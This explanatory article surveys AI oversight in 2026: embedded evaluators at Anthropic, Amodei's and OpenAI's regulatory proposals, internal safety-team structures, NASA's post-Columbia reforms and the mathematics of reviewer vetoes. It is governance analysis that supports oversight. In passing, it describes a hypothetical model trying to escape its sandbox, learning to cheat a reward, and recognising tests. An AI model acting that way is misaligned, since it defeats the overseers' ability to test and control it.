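The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. A company that ignores the accord breaks no law, and an auditor who found a serious danger would have only the powers the company had agreed to give.

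The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

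### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators started work in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

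Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level |

METR is at the third level and SecureBio is at the first. SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier Risk Report and is now examining the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may later give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and says the company was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

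Reuters reported that in negotiating the terms, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open. METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

OpenAI also promised embedded evaluators in September, but its progress is less clear. METR and Redwood Research completed the pilot review described earlier, which found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. A one-off review can show whether the monitors worked at the time, but embedded evaluators can also check whether the monitors still work after the company changes its systems.

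The independence of these evaluators is open to question because the companies choose them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies have given it free access to models. That makes it hard to buy METR's approval, but METR would still lose a great deal if a developer ended its access. Ending access would also hurt the developer, because people would ask why it had done so.

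Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. If each of the six METR employees read 1,000 transcripts a week and did nothing else, they would cover 6% of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitors flagged each week in August. They can find a serious fault without reading everything, but they have to choose where to look, and finding no faults there would be little evidence about the rest.

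### What can an evaluator do if the company rejects a warning?

Suppose METR's team concludes that M is too dangerous for the next stage of training, which starts in a week. The team tells Anthropic's risk staff, who take the warning to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If those two disagree with METR, training can go ahead. METR can publish its conclusion without their approval, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for another outside review, but neither step stops training. If METR needs a month to write the report and argue about redactions, the public will read the warning three weeks after training starts. An evaluator at the first level might not be able to publish the warning at all.

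A dispute of this kind may already have begun over how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR read the private version and found more doubt there. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

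The exact number matters because a doubling of the pace of AI progress is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy. The METR estimate mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, comes from a separate study of 5 November, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives the estimate's range as 1.3 to 3 times. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

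She may be right, but it depends on how one reads the policy. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, not all of it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its earlier level, short of a doubling. But Anthropic originally described the threshold relative to progress between 2018 and 2024, and METR used a later baseline. If progress was already faster by METR's baseline, a smaller contribution from AI could have pushed the pace past the threshold.

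Outsiders can't settle the question, because most of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose this only because it had negotiated the right to do so beforehand. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is now its Responsible Scaling Officer. He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is a good one if the details would help rivals, but readers have to trust either him or METR on that point.

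McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands under its policy. As Responsible Scaling Officer, he also shares the final decision on the company's Risk Reports. Even if he agreed with Cotra, the policy would not automatically require a delay, because that requirement depends on how Anthropic compares with its competitors.

A company could sign a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop its work, without waiting for a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose such contracts as a step between publishing more information and legislating. For example, Anthropic could agree not to start a training stage until METR approved it. Anthropic would then have to persuade METR before starting, rather than leaving METR to persuade the public afterwards. But the company could presumably let the contract lapse when it became inconvenient, which is the main argument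 for a law.

### Amodei's proposals for federal law

In the essay of 30 November that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law on frontier AI:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of training and internal use, as well as those of release.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations licensed by them, would carry out mandatory tests.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
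4. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
5. The law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The fifth principle would create the power to stop a model before it is finished, which regulators now lack. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also says the testing proposal would give the government authority to block unsafe models. Amodei called his text an early outline, and much would depend on who set the thresholds and what counted as enough improvement in safety.

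If M finished training on 1 March, the waiting period would bar the company from using it for capability research until 30 April at the earliest, or 30 May under the longer limit. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). M could still be dangerous during those weeks, for example if someone stole it, but the company could not yet use it to help build a stronger model.

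Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Companies would still be liable for harm they caused, even if they had followed the new rules.

#### Would China catch up?

Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China close the gap. Amodei accepts that the gap matters and wants to protect it by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off remote access from China to data centres, and acting against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. A larger lead would give American companies more room to be careful.

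He estimates that US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is six months, an American model that has waited 90 days is still about three months ahead of the best Chinese model. So even with the longest wait, American researchers would have better tools at first. They could lose that advantage over time, because Chinese developers could use each new model immediately and might improve faster. The objection is therefore weak against a single wait, but much stronger against a permanent rule that China doesn't adopt.

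Competition between US companies is a reason to prefer a law to voluntary delays. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic was postponing its next pretraining run. A federal law would make both companies wait.

#### Who would control the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also fears regulatory capture, in which large companies write the rules and use them to shut out newcomers.

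The cost of compliance lends Amodei's argument some support. If following the rules cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million would spend a fifth. A law that applied only to the largest developers would spare small companies that cost until they approached the frontier. Amodei's position on liability also counts against the idea that he is writing rules to benefit his own company, because a company trying to capture its regulator would usually want compliance to protect it from lawsuits.

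Officials would also need to understand the evidence. METR specialises in this work and had unusually deep access to Anthropic, yet researchers at both remained very unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. A new agency would find this even harder. It could license organisations like METR to do the testing, as Amodei suggests, but it would need enough experts of its own to notice a poor test or a tester who had become too close to the company. Without them, it might block a safe model or, perhaps more likely, approve a dangerous one because nobody there could challenge the company's account.

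### The statement from Altman and Brockman

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Besides the safeguard checks at each capability threshold described earlier, they proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They argued that better alignment alone would not remove the need for these limits, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became intelligent enough.

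Altman and Brockman also described a problem that no company can solve by itself. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. As a first step, OpenAI decided to publish how its perplexity scores change over time, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. This gives outsiders new information, although perplexity has weaknesses as a measure. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

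The statement gives outsiders no power to enforce any of this. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the proposal to make developers demonstrate their safeguards first, which could delay a model if someone independent judged the evidence. The criticism is fairer when applied to the proposed limit on intelligence, because Altman expects that limit to rise as confidence in safety grows. If developers decide when it rises, they could raise it each time a model gets close.

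### Are the proposals too weak?

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted much stronger measures. Common Dreams reported that AI safety experts thought the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, and Casar wants to ban any AI "too powerful for humans to control".

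Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks AI can be built safely, and fears that authoritarian states would build it first if democracies stopped. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone could tell in time that a model was too dangerous. If tests can reliably show this, it might be enough to let a regulator block individual models, and the public would keep the benefits of the rest. Otherwise, the regulator could approve a model that causes a disaster, and a ban set well below the dangerous level would be safer. But a ban would also need testers, because someone would have to decide which models were too powerful to control. An American ban would also not bind developers in China.

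Congress has not adopted either approach. Lotz reported that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Until a law passes, Anthropic and OpenAI can each resume training without asking anyone outside the company.

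## Should safety teams be separate, and should they hold a veto?

As long as no outsider can stop a model, people inside the company have to do it when needed. Each company must decide whether its safety staff work inside the capability teams or apart from them, and what happens when they object. Neither choice determines the other. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is separate from the training teams but can only advise, while a researcher on call can pause a job even if she works on training herself.

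### The case for separation

People tend to judge their own work generously, especially when a bad verdict would delay it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who test a model during training often also build it. They have strong incentives to release it quickly, and may play down a worrying result without realizing it. Suppose M, the imaginary model from earlier sections, tries to leave its sandbox in four of 200 tests. An engineer who has spent six months on M may dismiss these as glitches, while a separate tester may report that M tries to escape 2% of the time. Separating the tester from the training team removes one conflict of interest, but she still works for the same chief executive, may own the same shares, and depends on the training team for much of her information.

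Separation can also protect safety researchers' careers. A safety researcher inside a training team gets her performance review from the manager whose launch she may want to delay. If she works elsewhere, that manager has less power over her promotion. But a separate team is easier to close, as OpenAI showed when it closed its Superalignment team. Safety work spread across the training teams would be harder to shut down, though managers could gradually reassign the engineers doing it without anyone outside noticing.

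Finally, a separate team has a clear duty to object. If finding danger is someone's whole job, staying silent about it is a failure, whereas an engineer with other tasks can assume that somebody else will raise the problem. But everyone else may leave it to the safety team to look for danger, and managers may discount objections from people whose job is to make them.

### The case for integration

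Safety staff who work with the training team can influence a model earlier, which was Mark Chen's main reason for reorganising OpenAI's teams. If they help design a training task, they can fix a reward that would teach M to cheat, whereas a reviewer who first sees M a week before launch can only recommend releasing, restricting or delaying it. But if they later have to judge whether M is safe, they are partly judging their own work.

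Integrated staff also get better information, because they hear about odd results in casual conversation long before anyone writes a report. The best counterargument comes from a criticism of banks, summarised in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), that staff who were meant to check risks worked too closely with colleagues chasing profits and could pick up their attitude to risk. Integrated safety staff may likewise be less willing to act on the problems they hear about.

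Integration can also make safety a shared responsibility. An engineer who has to fix her own faulty training tasks has a reason to build them carefully. But when everyone is responsible and a deadline is close, each person can wait for someone else to object.

Most arguments for integrating safety teams are about doing safety work well, while most for separating them are about judging that work honestly. A company can therefore place the people who make a model safer inside the training teams and keep those who decide whether it is safe enough outside them.

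There is very little direct evidence on whether this would work better than either arrangement alone. No published study appears to compare how often separate and integrated teams at AI developers catch dangerous faults, or how often their warnings stop a model. Such a study would be difficult because there are only about a dozen frontier developers, they reorganise often, and they keep many stops and near misses secret. The closest thing to a comparison is a set of scores that Stelling and colleagues gave twelve companies' frameworks, but these rate only written commitments. The choice of structure therefore rests mainly on reasoning and other industries' experience.

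### Three lines of defence

Banks and most other listed companies say they use a mixed design called the three lines of defence. Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has worked out how an AI developer could adopt it.

| Line | Who is in it | What they do | An example with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers | Run the work and manage its risks | The head of M's RL run repairs a grader that rewards cheating |
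| Second | Risk, legal and compliance staff | Help the first line and challenge it | Risk staff ask why 30 training tasks fall short of the company's standard |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check the first two lines and report to the board | An auditor samples 200 approved tasks, finds 12 that nobody tested, and tells the directors |

Safety teams don't fit neatly into this table. Schuett thinks technical safety researchers rarely see themselves as managing the company's risks, and he would generally leave second-line work to others. Under his scheme, Anthropic's alignment staff do first-line work when they help repair training tasks. OpenAI's SAG is closer to a second line because it reviews other people's evidence.

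Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Part-time directors get most of their information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal audit can tell the directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is.

An auditor could be especially useful when a framework requires a pause. Schuett notes that because a pause is so expensive, staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their protections are good enough. An auditor could attend the meeting where they reach that conclusion, interview the people involved and read the evidence. Auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers. An Anthropic employee with a complaint about the chief executive could then reach the directors without going through anyone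 who works for him.

The three lines model doesn't give auditors a veto. They report problems to the directors, who decide whether to act. If M launches on Thursday and the audit committee meets next month, even a perfect audit won't stop the launch. Schuett also warns that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare testing models with checking governance. Model tests give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive, go out of date quickly and can delay a release. Governance checks, such as whether an executive can override a safety committee, are cheaper and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major model release about every 110 days. At that rate, a company that audited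 itself once a year would release about three models between audits.

The EU's code of practice gives developers a reason to try some version of this. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works and reporting the results to the board or a similar body. They don't have to give the job to internal auditors.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% said their organisation used the three lines model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for the third line alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, researchers found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. This does not show that audits prevent accidents. Critics also say the model creates a false sense of security, because "when there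 are several people in charge—no one really is".

### NASA before and after Columbia

NASA spent decades trying to make its safety staff more independent. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the shuttle's heat shield. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation and culture as much as the foam.

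NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. They found that this was not true in practice, and that safety staff had said little about years of earlier foam strikes.

NASA created separate safety offices after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, but it funded those offices through the programmes they were supposed to check. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give its head that authority, and other safety staff still depended on the programmes for funding. In 2002 a task force found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission.

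The Columbia accident supports both sides of the argument about separation, because NASA's safety offices depended too much on the shuttle programme and its debris experts were too far from the people making decisions. During Columbia's last flight, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team studied the foam strike. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the team was well led and had the right expertise, but it had a vague remit and little direct connection to the managers running the mission. This was the main reason communication about the debris was so poor.

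The investigators recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for "technical requirements and all waivers to them", according to the text published by Spaceflight Now. A waiver is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. Shuttle managers who wanted to fly with a known fault would have to ask someone outside their programme. The investigators also considered the 2002 task force's idea of three "keys" for each launch, held by NASA, its contractor and an independent safety group. They thought the scheme imperfect, but agreed that independent safety staff should be able to shut down launch preparations.

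NASA first gave the new authority to individual experts paid from a separate headquarters fund. SpaceRef reported that an outside task group thought this met the investigators' intent, because the shuttle programme's budget and schedule did not constrain the experts. About a year later, a new head of NASA moved the authority into the existing engineering departments, which combined integration with separation. Engineers there were closer to the work, but they still reported to the head of the agency separately from the programme managers, who could not change safety requirements.

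We can't tell from the shuttle's record how much these reforms helped. NASA lost two of its first 113 shuttle flights and none of the 22 after Columbia. Even at the old accident rate, NASA would have had about a two-in-three chance of flying 22 times without a loss.

The comparison with AI fails in several places:

- A shuttle launch happens at a fixed moment, so reviewers know when they have to decide. An AI model can become dangerous during training or while employees are using it.
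- NASA's engineers had written requirements for their hardware, so a waiver was a visible event. AI developers have few agreed requirements, for example on how rarely a model may try to escape, so an independent authority would first have to write them.
- NASA faced heavy pressure to keep to its schedule, but no rival was about to launch the same shuttle.
- NASA is a public agency, and outside investigators published a detailed account of its failures. A private company can keep most of an internal inquiry secret.
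- A heat shield doesn't behave differently because someone is inspecting it, but an AI model may recognise a test.

The lessons about money, communication and overconfidence probably carry over better. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the investigators had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. OpenAI became much more willing to stop work after the Hugging Face incident, but that willingness could fade too if nothing permanent supports it.

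### How much does a veto help?

A veto lets one person stop the work even if everyone else wants to continue. Whether this is a good idea depends partly on how often veto holders are wrong. Suppose three reviewers examine every model a company plans to release. Each wrongly blocks 10% of safe models and misses the danger in 20% of unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

If any one of the three reviewers can stop a release, a safe model goes ahead only if all three approve it. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the company wrongly stops 27.1% of safe models. An unsafe model gets through only if all three miss the danger, a chance of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

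Under majority rule, at least two reviewers have to make the same mistake:

False stops: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Misses: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

| Who can stop a release | Safe models wrongly stopped | Unsafe models missed |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer working alone | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| A majority of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Only all three together | 0.1% | 48.8% |

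Giving each reviewer a veto catches almost every unsafe model but blocks more than a quarter of the safe ones. If five in every 100 models are unsafe, vetoes would stop about 0.5 more unsafe models per 100 than majority rule would, and about 23 more safe ones. That is 48 extra false stops for each extra unsafe model caught. In the first of the earlier examples on when a stop is worth its cost, a needed stop prevented losses of 100 times its cost if everyone's losses counted, but only ten times if the company counted just its own. With those figures, the vetoes would be worth having for society but far too expensive for the company.

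#### Shared information and pressure

These results depend heavily on the reviewers making mistakes independently, but real reviewers often read the same test report. Suppose that for half of all models, the three rely entirely on one report and reach the same verdict, with the error rates of a single reviewer. Even if each has a veto, they now miss 10.4% of unsafe models (half of 20% plus half of 0.8%), 13 times as many as before. A fourth reviewer who read the same reports would reduce this only to 10.1%, while one who ran her own tests would help much more.

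Pressure has a similar effect because it biases every reviewer in the same direction. If a deadline makes each reviewer miss half of the unsafe models, three reviewers with vetoes will all miss 12.5% of them, even if their mistakes are otherwise independent. A veto can also increase the pressure, since one person's objection would cancel the launch. Managers might respond by showing that person less evidence or choosing a more agreeable replacement.

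A temporary veto would avoid some of these problems. One reviewer's objection could hold a release for ten days while someone new ran separate tests, and the company would then decide with better evidence. A mistaken objection would delay the release by ten days instead of stopping it altogether, so managers would have less reason to get rid of the veto.

Giving each reviewer a narrow question also helps. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the poll NASA takes before a launch, in which every station in mission control answers "go" or "no-go", and a single "no-go" delays the launch. With ten stations and a false alarm rate of 10% at each, the poll would delay 65% of safe launches. With a rate of 0.5% at each, it would delay only about 5%. A controller who checks one system against known limits can plausibly be that reliable. A reviewer asked whether M is safe can't be that reliable, but one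 asked whether the monitors were running throughout M's tests might be.

### "Who Can Say No?"

The launch poll is one of fifty older safeguards collected in *Who Can Say No?*, an October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues. They want developers to explain publicly who inside the company can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. They judge each answer by the earlier test: a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that the company has used or tested. A committee or job title doesn't count as a named person, and independent observers must watch any test of a stop. A company that has never used or tested a stop can say so instead.

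By this standard, even the better-documented stops of 2026 fall short, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named the people who ordered them.

Under the first of the paper's three proposed measures, staff would record each important decision in writing before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether anyone could still undo the decision. The public would see a summary that named the decision-maker but not the people who objected, so that junior staff could object safely.

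Second, an outside supervisor would work inside each company and could halt any of a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run. This goes further than the embedded evaluators who started work at Anthropic in October. The companies would pay into a shared fund run by an independent body, so no company would pay its own supervisor directly.

Third, each developer would publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If a new model is ready every 80 days and reviewers spend 100 days on each, one at a time, they finish checking the first model 100 days after it is ready and the fifth 180 days after. Rosenbacke and colleagues use "review debt" to mean the unresolved problems that a company carries from one model to the next. They don't treat build and review times as a measure of safety, since a long review can still be a bad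 one.

The fifty older safeguards make these ideas easier to understand but, as the authors acknowledge, don't show that the ideas would work at an AI developer. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

#### Cost and speed

Keeping the records should take little work. If a release depends on 300 important decisions and each record takes four hours, the total is 1,200 hours, or about 30 weeks of one person's work. A supervisor would cost much more, and the paper acknowledges that the fixed costs would be hardest on small developers.

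Delay could be the larger drawback. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that surgeons, pilots and auditors all sign for their decisions, and claim that this slows none of them down. They give no evidence for this, and while a signature takes little time, a serious challenge before each decision takes longer. If 20 of M's 300 decisions each held up all other work for a day, M would be 20 days late. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that customers would reward a developer that could show who had checked its model. But they admit that if customers don't ask, the first company to adopt the measures would pay for them and get nothing in return.

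The proposals are also too slow for emergencies. An AI agent may do damage within seconds, before a named person can respond, so a company would still need monitors that can stop the agent automatically.

#### Scapegoating

Putting one person's name on a decision could make it easier to blame that person for everyone's mistakes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that many investigations identify the part that broke and the person most closely connected with it. The organisation then replaces both, and everyone believes the problem is solved even though the organisation's own faults remain.

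Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this in two ways. The named person must be senior, which makes it harder for executives to pass the blame to a junior employee. Anyone reviewing the decision later would check whether that person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, and would not punish a reasonable decision just because it turned out badly. They concede that some risk remains, because people who fear blame tend to choose the decision that is easiest to defend. Their example is a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to operate on very sick patients. Someone in charge of M's release might likewise stop it without good reason, or approve it because every other company had released something similar.

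The record would be fairer if it also covered the conditions under which the named person had to decide. Suppose M's release manager asks for six weeks of tests and the chief executive allows nine days. If M then causes harm, the record should show that the release manager decided to launch and the chief executive decided to shorten the tests.
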